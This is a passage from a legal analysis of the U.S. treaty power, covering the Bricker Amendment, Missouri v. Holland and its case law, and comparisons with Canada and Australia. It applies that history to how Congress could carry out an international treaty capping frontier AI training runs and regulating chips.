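The "which clause" would have written into the Constitution most of what Bradley later argued was already there, including the rule that treaties are subject to the same limits as Congress. It went further than Bradley by requiring a statute even for treaties on subjects within Congress's powers.

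By 1953 the clause would have restricted Congress less than in 1920, because the Supreme Court had since broadened the commerce power. It would have mattered most for inheritance, family law, local crime and, as lawyers then understood Congress's powers, civil rights.

The third clause let Congress regulate executive agreements and applied the limits on treaties to them. Without it, a President could have avoided the other two clauses by not calling an agreement a treaty.

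### The case against the amendment

Eisenhower objected mainly that the President needed more flexibility in foreign affairs than the amendment would allow. In January 1954 he argued that it would weaken the country in negotiations by giving the states a part in foreign policy, as the Articles of Confederation had done. He wrote to William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, that approving it would signal to the world that the United States "intends to withdraw from its leadership in world affairs".

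*The Charlotte News* reported that at a press conference on February 3 he said he would still accept a text making clear that no treaty could violate the Constitution. By then the negotiations centred on a draft by Walter George, a veteran Democrat from Georgia. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Bricker and the administration both accepted three of its four parts, including a requirement that the Senate record how each member voted on a treaty. The fourth, on executive agreements, was still in doubt.

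Outside the government, Erwin Griswold, dean of Harvard Law School, and Owen Roberts, a retired Supreme Court justice, organized the Committee for the Defense of the Constitution. They warned that the amendment would give Congress too much power and make the American way of approving treaties "the most cumbersome in the world". Bricker replied in the Senate that his text would only put the United States in the same position as practically every other country. Many countries do require a statute before a treaty changes domestic law, but in Britain, for example, the government does not also need a two-thirds vote in one house of the legislature.

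The Justice Department made more technical objections in a memorandum that Knowland read to the Senate shortly before the vote on Bricker's text. The department complained that the phrase "internal law" had no settled legal meaning and predicted years of litigation. It also warned that the President could not give even an urgent agreement domestic effect while Congress was out of session. George was furious that senators had asked for the memorandum, since the President has no formal role in amending the Constitution. He said he would resign his seat before he let the Attorney General decide such a question for him.

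Fulbright and Knowland made a different objection to George's draft, which required Congress to approve an executive agreement before it could become domestic law. They thought the draft would invite Presidents to replace treaties with agreements that needed only ordinary majorities in both houses. George answered that Fulbright was willing to trust one man but not a majority of Congress. George had the better argument, because Presidents were already making trade agreements under authority that ordinary majorities had given them. But Fulbright had reason to worry that the draft would make the practice look more legitimate and so encourage it.

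### What the Senate voted on in February 1954

The "which clause" was dropped before the final votes. On February 25 the Senate considered a new section by Bricker that would have made a treaty or executive agreement domestic law only if Congress passed a statute. The Senate could have made an exception for a treaty by a two-thirds vote. The section did not require that the statute be one Congress could have passed without the treaty.

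Bricker told his colleagues that the vote would be a fair test of support for his amendment. He lost 42 to 50. Senator Homer Ferguson of Michigan then had the Senate remove some of the committee's remaining language, and the resolution he described afterward did not include the "which clause."

George next offered his own draft as a substitute for the whole resolution. It provided that no treaty or other agreement could conflict with the Constitution, and that an agreement "other than a treaty" could become domestic law only through an act of Congress. It also required recorded votes on treaties.

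| Date in 1954 | Question before the Senate | Votes for and against | Votes needed | Which clause in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Add Bricker's section on treaties and executive agreements | 42–50 | Simple majority | No |
| February 26 | Replace the resolution with George's text | 61–30 | Simple majority | No |
| February 26 | Pass George's text | 60–31 | 61, or two thirds of those voting | No |

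Harley Kilgore of West Virginia arrived late for the final vote and cast the "no" that defeated George's text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Bricker Amendment* gives much of the credit to Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate's Democratic minority leader. Johnson had persuaded George to write a substitute to draw support away from Bricker.

George's text would have restricted the President's power to make agreements alone but would have left *Missouri v. Holland* intact. In the debate, George called himself a strong believer in states' rights, but he said the states had given up the power to make treaties and the Tenth Amendment did not limit that power. Holmes had reasoned in much the same way.

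Accounts often blur these differences. The teaching text from Princeton University, for example, quotes the which clause and then says the Senate "decisively defeated" the amendment. But the version that reached the final vote lacked the clause and failed by one vote.

None of these three votes was about reversing Holmes's rule, so the near miss is poor evidence that sixty senators wanted to overturn it, and the defeat does not show that the Senate approved of it.

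### Giving up the human rights treaties

Eisenhower's administration had meanwhile removed one of the main reasons for the amendment. In April 1953 Dulles told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the United States would not join the UN's human rights covenants, so Congress could not use them to regulate matters otherwise left to the states. The decision helped win over Republican senators, but it also gave Bricker's supporters much of what they wanted in practice.

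Bricker kept trying, and in 1956 the Judiciary Committee approved another version, which he wrote and Senator Everett Dirksen of Illinois sponsored. The committee's vote was 11 to 2, according to Time's *The Constitution*, but the full Senate never voted on this version. *Reid v. Covert* removed the fear about the Bill of Rights in 1957, and Bricker lost his seat in 1958.

The policy outlasted him. The Senate did not consent to the Genocide Convention until 1986, almost 37 years after Truman had asked it to. The United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and conventions on torture and racial discrimination in 1994. Each time, the Senate attached conditions similar to the limits Bricker's supporters had wanted.

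### The conditions on later treaties

The Senate addressed several of the old fears by attaching conditions to treaties. It consented to the Genocide Convention on the condition that nothing in it required or authorized legislation that the Constitution prohibits. It declared that the main articles of the 1992 covenant were not self-executing, so an American court could not use them as the California appeals court had used the Charter. Both George and the Justice Department had pointed out in 1954 that the Senate could attach such conditions treaty by treaty, without an amendment.

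The Senate also added a federalism understanding. Under the one for the 1992 covenant, the federal government would carry out the treaty to the extent that it "exercises legislative and judicial jurisdiction" over the subject, and state and local governments would carry out the rest.

The understanding concerns who will implement the covenant within the United States. The whole covenant still binds the country, so its obligations to other countries are not reduced. The understanding suggests that the Senate did not expect Congress to use its power under *Missouri v. Holland*, though it does not expressly give up that power. The scholars who later proposed using the covenant to revive laws that the Supreme Court had struck down would have had to explain why the understanding did not undercut their proposal.

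Bricker himself had argued that conditions could not protect the states. In 1951 the Senate had consented to the Charter of the Organization of American States on the condition that none of its provisions "shall be considered as enlarging the powers of the Federal Government". Bricker called this condition useless. Under Holmes's rule, Congress gets its power to carry out a treaty from the Constitution, and the Senate cannot take that power away by itself. According to the Congressional Record, Bricker quoted a report by New York lawyers who opposed any amendment but admitted that such a condition might not work. He claimed that his own text would make it work. But after he gave up the "which" clause, that text would not have stopped Congress from using Holmes's rule.

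His argument is persuasive against a condition that only describes the powers of Congress, but weaker against one that changes what the United States promises. If the country never promises to punish a purely local crime, a federal statute against that crime is much harder to defend as a way of carrying out the treaty.

The United States made a reservation of this second kind when it joined the UN convention against organized crime in 2005. According to the reservation, federal criminal law generally covers conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce or another federal interest. A few purely local offences might fall outside federal law and also escape adequate punishment under state law. The government could have asked Congress to close this gap by relying on *Missouri v. Holland*, but instead it reserved the right not to meet the convention's requirements fully in those cases. It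 thereby accepted for this treaty roughly the limit that the "which" clause would have imposed on every treaty.

Louis Henkin objected to the conditions on the human rights treaties in a 1995 article subtitled "The Ghost of Senator Bricker". He thought Congress already had all the power it needed to carry out the treaties, so federalism was no reason to limit what the United States committed to. In his view, the country was promising almost nothing beyond its existing law and was keeping the treaties out of its courts. He thought the conditions were achieving what Bricker had sought through his amendment, which was defeated in 1954.

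Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith replied in 2000 that the conditions had made it politically possible to join these treaties. The timing supports their argument, since the Senate approved none of the four treaties until it had conditions to attach. But Henkin was right about the drawback, because a country that promises only what its law already requires gives other governments little reason to change their own laws.

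### The disability convention

Attaching conditions to a treaty does not guarantee that the Senate will approve it. The UN adopted a convention on the rights of people with disabilities in 2006, and the United States signed it in 2009. American law already met most of the convention's requirements, because the convention's drafters had borrowed heavily from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee added a federalism reservation and a declaration that the convention was not self-executing.

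The Senate voted on the convention on December 4, 2012. Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader who was severely injured in the Second World War, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The vote was 61 to 38, five short of two thirds. Eight Republicans voted for it, and all 38 senators who voted against it were Republicans.

Opponents argued that the convention threatened American sovereignty and might let officials overrule parents who taught disabled children at home. Education is mainly a state matter, so the homeschooling objection resembled Holman's fear about UN treaties. The conditions largely answered the opponents' legal objections, and supporters were not asking for a new statute.

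Timing was an issue as well as treaty power. Thirty-six Republican senators had already signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Some of them might have voted differently at another time, though the Senate has not voted on the convention since. Still, the result shows that a third of the Senate may oppose a treaty even if it would change little at home.

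### What this means for an AI treaty

The attempt to reverse *Missouri v. Holland* by amendment failed, so a treaty on frontier AI could still give Congress power it would not otherwise have. The difficulty would be getting the Senate's consent, which takes 67 votes if every senator attends. A ban on large training runs would change far more at home than the disability convention would have, and its opponents could use the same arguments about sovereignty and the states. Its supporters would have a better reply than the convention's supporters had in 2012, because in return the United States would get other countries' promises to stop their own companies from carrying out such runs.

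Senators would probably ask for conditions, and some would barely weaken the treaty. A declaration that the treaty was not self-executing would hardly matter, since an effective ban would need a statute anyway. By Bricker's own argument, a statement that the treaty did not enlarge federal power would leave Congress's power as it was. But a judge looking for a reason to read the statute narrowly, as Roberts did in *Bond*, might cite it.

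A reservation like the one for organized crime could do more damage. Suppose the United States promised to stop only those training runs that Congress could regulate without the treaty. The reservation would change nothing if the commerce power covers every large run, but otherwise the promise would not cover the runs that the government needed *Missouri v. Holland* to regulate. Other governments might then ask for their own exceptions, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI already has a special clause for federal states.

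The President's negotiators could try to limit the damage by offering senators a narrower reservation. It could leave smaller models and the everyday use of AI to the states' existing powers, while keeping the promise to stop any training run above the cap. This would address the concerns of senators worried about chatbots in local schools, and a company in California could not use the reservation to argue that its giant training run was a local matter.

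## What happened where the power was used and where it was refused

Critics of *Missouri v. Holland* predict that it will let Congress legislate on anything. Its defenders predict that without it the United States would break its promises to other countries. Congress has had this power for more than a century, so the critics' prediction can be checked against its record. The defenders' prediction is harder to test in the United States, but it can be examined in Canada, where the highest court refused the national parliament such a power in 1937. Australia's High Court upheld a similar power in 1983.

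### A kidnapping in Manhattan and torture in Liberia

Few American statutes have needed a treaty to be upheld in court, because the government can usually defend them under the commerce power. The exceptions mostly concern violent crimes with some foreign connection.

In April 1992 Chen De Yian and several other men tried to force Chan Fung Chung into a car in Manhattan. They planned to hold him until his family paid a ransom, but a firefighter and an off-duty police officer stopped them. Chen pleaded guilty to state weapons charges and served 18 months. Federal prosecutors then charged him under the Hostage Taking Act, which Congress had passed in 1984 to carry out an international convention against hostage-taking. He pleaded guilty again but kept the right to argue on appeal that Congress had no power over an ordinary kidnapping.

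In *United States v. Wang Kun Lue* (1998), a case named after another defendant, the Second Circuit upheld the conviction based on the treaty alone. The judges thought the statute only had to be rationally related to the convention, and it copied the convention's wording in every important respect. They admitted that the treaty power must have "certain outer limits, as yet undefined", and cited a law professor's example of a national health care system created by a treaty with Canada. They also repeated Louis Henkin's mistaken claim about the drafting of the Necessary and Proper Clause, but their ruling did not depend on it.

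This case comes closer than the others to what the critics fear, since kidnapping is a crime in every state and Chen wanted money, not political concessions. But the Act does not cover a kidnapping inside the United States if the kidnappers and victims are all Americans and the kidnappers are still in the country, unless they are trying to coerce the federal government. Congress followed a similar exception in the convention for crimes within one country, and so left most American kidnappings to the states.

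Roy Belfast, the American-born son of the Liberian president Charles Taylor, committed his crimes in Liberia. He argued that the federal Torture Act was invalid because it defined torture more broadly than the UN Convention against Torture. The Eleventh Circuit's *USA v. Roy M. Belfast, Jr* (2010) held that Congress could pass the Act to carry out the convention. Slight differences in wording did not matter as long as the Act was rationally related to the convention, according to the International Crimes Database's summary, *Roy M Belfast, Jr*.

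The same court upheld the Hostage Taking Act after *Bond*, in the case of a man named Noel. The Congressional Research Service's *Hostage-Taking Statute Covers Kidnapping for Ransom Abroad* explains that the judges again relied on the treaty. *Bond* made courts interpret these statutes more carefully, but courts still used treaties to uphold them.

### Americans who abuse children abroad

Most of the recent disputes concern a statute that punishes Americans who sexually abuse children in other countries. In 2002, the United States joined a UN protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. The protocol requires countries to criminalize certain acts "as a minimum", but it does not specifically address abuse in which nobody pays. The American statute also covers such abuse, so courts have had to decide how far beyond a treaty Congress may go.

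Joseph Park was teaching English in Vietnam when, according to the indictment, he abused a boy and produced child pornography. A trial judge dismissed the charges, ruling that neither the treaty nor Congress's power over foreign commerce supported them. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Ricky Park* (2019) reversed that decision, relying mainly on the treaty and adding that the foreign commerce power "bolstered" Congress's authority. The judges thought the wider prohibition helped carry out the treaty by closing gaps in enforcement.

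The treaty mattered more in the case of Micky Rife, a teacher from Kentucky who abused two pupils in Cambodia. The abuse involved no payment, and he had moved there years earlier, so the Sixth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Micky Rife* (2022) that the foreign commerce power did not cover his crimes. That left the treaty as the only legal basis for his 21-year sentence.

Judge Raymond Kethledge upheld the conviction "[b]ased on *Holland* alone", as precedent required, but he plainly disliked the result. He warned that a treaty on climate change or infectious diseases "might empower Congress to regulate virtually any conduct it chose". He compared that power to the one the British Parliament claimed over the American colonies in the Declaratory Act of 1766, "in all cases whatsoever". Judge Jane Stranch agreed with the result but objected that the court didn't need to rule on foreign commerce,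 because the treaty settled the case.

Kethledge called it "merely a fortuity" that Rife's crimes took place overseas. That is fair as a matter of legal principle, since Holmes's rule also applies inside the United States. But the location matters a great deal when judging how the rule has affected the states, because federal prosecutors took no case away from Kentucky by charging Rife with crimes in Cambodia.

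In February 2025 the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of Corrigan Clay, who had abused his adopted child in Haiti. It held that the treaty and the foreign commerce power were each enough to support the law he was convicted under. Clay argued that Holmes's sentence about the bird statute in Missouri v. Holland was only dictum. The court replied that the sentence had to be part of the holding because it was the main reason, and perhaps the only one, Holmes gave for upholding that statute.

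The opinion also shows how a treaty can support a law when the commerce power might not. The government had argued that unpaid abuse feeds the commercial sex trade, partly because its victims are more likely to be commercially exploited later. The judges doubted that the commerce power could rest on such a long chain of causes, but they accepted similar reasoning under the treaty because the Necessary and Proper Clause requires only a rational connection.

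The Third Circuit named four limits on Congress's power to carry out treaties. The statutes must respect the Bill of Rights, and Congress may not defend a doubtful statute by citing a treaty that is only "tangentially related" to it. Courts should avoid reading statutes in ways that violate international law, and political pressure at home and abroad discourages overreach. Only the first two limits would let a judge strike down a statute.

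Two of the three judges, David Porter and Thomas Ambro, agreed with the result but urged the Supreme Court to clarify *Missouri v. Holland*. Ambro had made the same request in 2012, when his court heard *Bond*.

| Court and defendant | Conduct | What the court relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 1998 (Chen, in *Lue*) | Attempted kidnapping in Manhattan | Treaty alone |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2010 (Belfast) | Torture in Liberia | Treaty alone |
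| D.C. Circuit, 2019 (Park) | Sexual abuse in Vietnam | Mainly the treaty, with foreign commerce in support |
| Sixth Circuit, 2022 (Rife) | Sexual abuse in Cambodia | Treaty alone |
| Third Circuit, 2025 (Clay) | Sexual abuse in Haiti | Treaty and foreign commerce, each sufficient |

### A statute that a treaty did not save

A Michigan case came closer to what critics feared from broad human rights treaties. Federal prosecutors charged Jumana Nagarwala, an emergency room doctor, and seven others over the genital cutting of nine girls. The prosecutors defended the federal ban on the practice partly as a way to carry out the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has general provisions on equality and the protection of children but does not mention genital cutting.

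In November 2018 Judge Bernard Friedman held that neither the treaty nor the commerce power supported the federal ban on female genital mutilation. Just Security's *Female Genital Mutilation and the Treaty Power* reports that the Justice Department appealed, then decided in April 2019 not to defend the statute. The appeals court dismissed the case that September, according to *Department of Justice Declines to Defend the Constitutionality of a Statute* (2020). Congress later rewrote the ban so that each prosecution needs a link to interstate or foreign commerce, or to federal territory.

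One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and an appeals court might have reversed it. Still, the judge found that a vague treaty did not justify a federal criminal law about conduct inside a state, and Congress then fixed the law using one of its ordinary powers.

Congress has not used treaties to gain anything close to a general police power. But its restraint does not prove that Holmes's rule is safe. For most of the period, the commerce power was so broad that Congress had little reason to rely on treaties, and the Senate attached conditions to the human rights treaties that Congress might otherwise have used. If the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the commerce power, Congress would have more reason to use treaties to extend its authority.

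The cases also show that having the power does not guarantee that a country will keep its promises. A UN committee complained in 2008 that American law did not cover all the offences in the child protection protocol when Americans committed them abroad. In 2013 Congress extended the law to Americans living in other countries. It did not extend the law to the production of child pornography there until 2015, more than twelve years after the United States joined the protocol.

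### The Supreme Court since Bond

The Supreme Court has used *Missouri v. Holland* since *Bond* without reconsidering it. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), it upheld a federal statute on the adoption and fostering of Native American children. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion cited Holmes for the point that a treaty can let Congress deal with matters it could not otherwise reach. She treated treaties as one of several sources of Congress's power over Native American affairs, so the citation did not decide the case, but it shows that a majority was willing to repeat Holmes's rule nine years after three justices tried to limit the treaty power in *Bond*.

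The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) described the opinion in Rife's case as an invitation to revisit the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal later that year. It also declined to hear *Corrigan Clay, Petitioner v. United States* on November 17, 2025, after the Justice Department opposed review.

Refusing to hear a case does not mean the Court agrees with the decision below. Clay's case was a poor test of Holmes's rule because his conviction was also supported by the foreign commerce power. Rife's was much better, since a court had already ruled out that power as a basis. At least four justices must vote to hear an appeal, so the lower-court judges' request had not persuaded enough of them.

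### Canada's labour treaties

The bird treaty divided American lawyers but caused less trouble in Canada. Section 132 of the British North America Act of 1867, Canada's founding constitution, let the national Parliament carry out treaties between the British Empire and foreign countries. Britain had made the bird treaty for the Empire, so Parliament could implement it by law in 1917 even though the provinces controlled most hunting.

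Canada then began to make treaties in its own name. In 1935 Parliament passed three statutes to carry out conventions of the International Labour Organization. The statutes required a weekly day of rest, limited working hours and provided for minimum wages. The provinces normally regulated employment, and the Supreme Court of Canada split three to three over whether the statutes were valid.

The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck down all three statutes in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. Lord Atkin reasoned that section 132 covered treaties that bound Canada as part of the Empire, but not those Canada had made for itself. Nothing else in the constitution gave Parliament power over treaties as such. He wrote that the federal government could not, "merely by making promises to foreign countries, clothe itself with legislative authority"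 that the constitution denied it.

Under the decision, Canada could still make treaties on any subject, but only the level of government that controlled the subject could pass laws to carry them out. Curtis Bradley proposes a similar rule for the United States. In the short term, the Canadian decision caused the embarrassment that defenders of Holmes's rule predict, because Canada had already ratified the labour conventions and Parliament could no longer enforce them across the country.

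Canada's federal government now usually consults the provinces before joining a treaty that requires provincial legislation, and sometimes waits for them to pass it. When Canada joined the Hague convention on child abduction in 1983, it applied the convention at first only to the provinces that were ready. By 1987 it applied in all ten. During negotiations for a trade agreement with Canada, the European Union wanted the provinces to take part because they controlled much of the government purchasing that European companies hoped to compete for.

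Consultation can take much longer. Canada did not ratify the International Labour Organization's 1949 convention on collective bargaining until 2017, though the division of powers was only one reason for the delay. The United States has had Holmes's rule throughout, but it has not ratified that convention and has joined far fewer labour conventions than Canada. Political will seems to matter more for these conventions than the legal power to implement them.

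A dispute over religious schools is better evidence for the defenders. Ontario funded Catholic schools but not those of other religions, and in 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The federal government replied that education was a provincial matter, and Ontario declined to change its policy. Canada had consulted the provinces before joining the covenant, but the federal government still could not make Ontario comply.

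The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a weaker example because Parliament had more power than it used. Alberta opposed the treaty, and Canada missed its target badly and withdrew. But in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a national minimum price on carbon under Parliament's general power to make laws for "peace, order and good government". In 1988 the court had upheld a ban on dumping waste at sea under the same power, treating an international convention as evidence that marine pollution was a national concern. Canadian courts have therefore softened the 1937 ruling without overturning it.

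### Australia's dam

Australia's constitution gives its Parliament power over "external affairs". In the early 1980s the state of Tasmania planned a hydroelectric dam that would have flooded part of the Franklin River valley. The area was on the World Heritage List, which UNESCO keeps under a 1972 treaty that Australia had joined. A new federal government passed a law in 1983 to stop the dam, and Tasmania argued that how it used its land and rivers was its own business.

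The High Court ruled against Tasmania by four votes to three. The majority held that the external affairs power lets Parliament carry out a treaty on a subject it could not otherwise control. It held that the law must still be "appropriate and adapted" to carrying out the treaty. The ruling stopped the dam, but the Court struck down some other parts of the legislation. It also upheld some provisions under Parliament's separate power over corporations.

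Chief Justice Harry Gibbs dissented. Like Scalia thirty years later, he feared that a government able to make treaties on almost any subject could give its parliament power over almost anything. He had more reason to worry than Scalia, because the Australian government can join a treaty without a vote in either house.

State power did shrink in Australia. The federal government used treaties to protect forests in Tasmania and Queensland, and in 1994 it passed a law against Tasmania's ban on sex between men after the UN Human Rights Committee criticized the ban. It also used labour conventions to support national rules on minimum wages, equal pay and dismissal, most of which the High Court upheld in 1996. These rules covered much the same subjects that Canada's Parliament had been unable to regulate in 1937.

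Australian judges required a treaty to be specific enough to show what its members must do, and they struck down one ground for challenging a dismissal because it went beyond the conventions. These limits resemble those that Michael Ramsey and Carlos Vázquez propose for the United States, although they give Parliament more latitude than Ramsey would. The Australian judges have shown that courts can compare a statute with a treaty and reject only the parts that go beyond it.

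Gibbs's wider fear has not come true. Australian states still run schools, hospitals and police forces. They have lost a great deal of power since the Second World War, but treaties were only a contributing cause, not the main one. The federal government took over income tax in 1942 and made the states depend on its grants. In 2005 it used its power over corporations to bring most private employment under a national law, which the High Court upheld the next year.

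### Why the three records are hard to compare

Australian judges were interpreting an express grant of power over external affairs. Canadian judges had a clause about treaties that no longer fitted the way Canada made them. Americans have to find the power to implement treaties in the Necessary and Proper Clause. The outcomes in Canada and Australia therefore cannot settle what the American text means.

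They are also an uncertain guide to what would happen if the Supreme Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*. Canadian courts have read the federal power over trade much more narrowly than American courts have read the commerce power. Congress already regulates wages and working hours across most of the American economy without any treaty, so it would not face the problem Canada faced in 1937.

Criminal law creates the opposite difficulty, because Canada's Parliament has a general power over crime and Congress does not. Parliament can punish kidnapping or torture without asking the provinces. Losing Holmes's rule could therefore hurt the United States in an area where Canada has managed easily, and we can't estimate the damage from Canada's record.

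These records also omit treaties that governments decided not to make. A Canadian minister who expects a province to refuse to carry out a treaty may never sign it, and an American President may give up on one because 34 senators oppose it. The first case leaves no broken promise to count, and the second leaves no new federal power. Other governments trying to negotiate a common limit on AI training runs would notice both failures.

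## Whether rules on frontier AI need the treaty power at all

Congress could carry out most promises about frontier AI without relying on *Missouri v. Holland*, because the commerce power has grown since 1920 and now covers nearly everything a large AI company does. But the Supreme Court has set limits on that power and could tighten them, and a few of the rules proposed for an AI agreement already come close to those limits.

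### Wheat and marijuana

In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court ruled against a farmer who had grown more wheat than a federal quota allowed and used it on his own farm. As the Cato Institute (2026) explains in a critical account, the Court reasoned that Congress may regulate local activities if their combined economic effect on interstate commerce is substantial. Thousands of farmers who feed their animals home-grown wheat instead of buying it change the national price, even though one farmer does not.

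The Court went further in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), because Congress wanted to suppress a market rather than manage one. According to Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at home for back pain, and Angel Raich got marijuana free from two caregivers. California allowed this for medical use, and county officials who came to Monson's house concluded that she had done nothing wrong, but federal agents destroyed her plants after a three-hour standoff.

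The two women lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress may regulate a whole class of economic activities if it has a rational basis for believing that the class substantially affects interstate commerce. Judges do not have to decide whether the effect is real and may not exempt individual cases because they are trivial. Federal officers would struggle to tell home-grown marijuana from trafficked marijuana, so an exemption would leave "a gaping hole" in the drug laws.

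Justice Scalia agreed with the result but relied more heavily on the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, Congress could regulate local activity that was not itself commerce if that was necessary to control an interstate market.

A frontier training run is a much easier case for federal commerce power than the six cannabis plants in *Raich*. The company buys chips made abroad and sells access to the finished model nationwide. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* adds that the training data comes from across the internet and that model files are not tied to one place. The commerce power can apply even if the chips never leave California. The law firm MBHB applies *Raich* to AI in *Constitutional Collision* and expects states that challenge Congress's authority to face "an uphill battle".

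### Guns, violence and health insurance

The Court has found limits to the commerce power three times since 1995. It struck down the ban on guns near schools in *Lopez*, and a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court in *United States v. Morrison* (2000). In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance.

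According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, all three decisions depended on finding that the people involved were not engaged in commerce. The government had gone farthest in 2012, when it tried to regulate people for not buying something. That reasoning would not help a company that trains a model to sell it.

The *Raich* majority also noted that the challengers in *Lopez* and *Morrison* attacked a whole statute or provision, whereas Raich and Monson accepted that the drug law was valid and asked only for an exemption. This distinction matters for drafting an AI statute. A hobbyist seeking an exemption from a comprehensive law on chips, training and models would be in Raich's position. If Congress passed a separate act against amateur AI research, a challenger could attack the whole act, as the defendant did in *Lopez*.

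The 2012 decision left Congress another option, because the Court upheld the insurance requirement as a tax. Congress had regulated through taxes before. Until 1970 most federal drug laws were written as revenue laws, and the taxes and paperwork in the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 curtailed the trade in practice without formally banning it. Congress could put a very heavy tax on training compute, but other governments might not accept that as a ban, since a rich enough company could pay the tax and train its model.

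### A dispute about home-made whisky

A case before the Supreme Court could change how far Congress may regulate conduct in people's homes. Federal law has banned distilling spirits at home since the 1860s, and offenders face up to five years in prison. *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban eleven days apart in April 2026. The Sixth Circuit upheld it against John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner. The Fifth Circuit sided with members of a hobby distillers' association in Texas, and on October 19 the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision.

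In the Texas case, *Department of Justice v. McNutt*, the trial judge ruled that the commerce power could not support the ban, because the ban was not part of a comprehensive scheme to regulate the supply of and demand for liquor. The government did not contest this ruling on appeal, according to the appeals court, as quoted in Buckeye Institute's *Wall Street Journal Distills What's at Stake*. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Department of Justice therefore asked only whether the ban was a necessary and proper way to collect the tax on spirits, so the case is not directly about the commerce power.

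Ream went further in his own petition, asking the Court to overrule *Raich* or sharply narrow it, according to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026). Randy Barnett, who represented Raich and Monson in 2005, supported the request in a brief. Barnett (2026) proposed that the Court at least declare that *Raich* does not cover home distilling for personal consumption. The justices chose the Texas case, as the Justice Department preferred, so they can decide it without revisiting *Raich*.

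*McNutt* still matters to an AI agreement because of the word "proper". The law professor Ilya Somin, who thinks the home distilling ban is unconstitutional, explains in *Supreme Court Will Hear Necessary and Proper Clause Case on Federal Law* (2026) that under the 2012 decision, a law is proper only if the power it uses is "ancillary" to one of the government's listed powers and not a "great, substantive and independent" power. The Fifth Circuit thought the distilling ban failed this test because the government's reasoning would let Congress punish almost anything people do at home that might hide taxable activity.

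The government's argument about home stills would apply equally well to AI chips. Congress banned the stills because distillers were evading the tax, and it might ban large clusters of chips in private homes because people could use them to evade a limit on training. If the government wins *McNutt*, that kind of preventive rule will be easier to defend.

If the government loses, the treaty power might not save the rule, because a statute that carries out a treaty also depends on the Necessary and Proper Clause. A company or hobbyist could argue that the power to regulate every home computer is too great to be ancillary to making treaties. The Court might answer that treaties are different, but its earlier decision against the government could also weaken the treaty power as a basis for an AI statute.

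### What one detailed draft would require

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, but their draft is still useful as a test because it is strict and detailed.

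Each country would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The main limit is a thousand times lower than the 10^27 cap that the California company broke in the earlier example. It is also below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. The drafters chose a low figure partly because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computing. The coalition's technical body could revise both figures unless the United States or China objected.

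The rules on hardware would apply to any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities, although large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

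The coalition could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements to check what the chips at the data centres were doing. If it could not tell, the chips would have to be switched off. It could also demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Countries would ban or monitor research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain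 legal.

A similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same main thresholds but gives the work to a new international agency with a 15-member council. The draft says its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and presents the text only as an illustration.

Congress would have to pass a statute for either version, since each country only "agrees to ban and prohibit" the large runs. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents for such a statute. One is the 1998 law on chemical weapons, which covers anyone with a toxic chemical and led to the prosecution of Carol Bond. The other is a set of Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those amendments mainly regulate industry, so the commerce power easily supports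 them. An AI statute would be safest if it followed the ozone law and dealt first with companies and the things they buy and sell.

### The draft's rules one by one

The table shows whether the commerce power would be enough for each type of rule under current law, and what a treaty could add. It omits limits such as free speech, protection from unreasonable searches, and compensation for taken property, which apply with or without a treaty.

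| Rule | Is the commerce power enough? | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large commercial training runs | Yes, almost certainly | Matching bans in other countries, and a second legal basis if the Court drastically narrowed the commerce power |
| Control of chip sales and a register of chips | Yes | Matching controls by other countries that make or sell chips |
| Inspection of commercial data centres | Yes | Access to data centres abroad, in return for admitting foreign inspectors |
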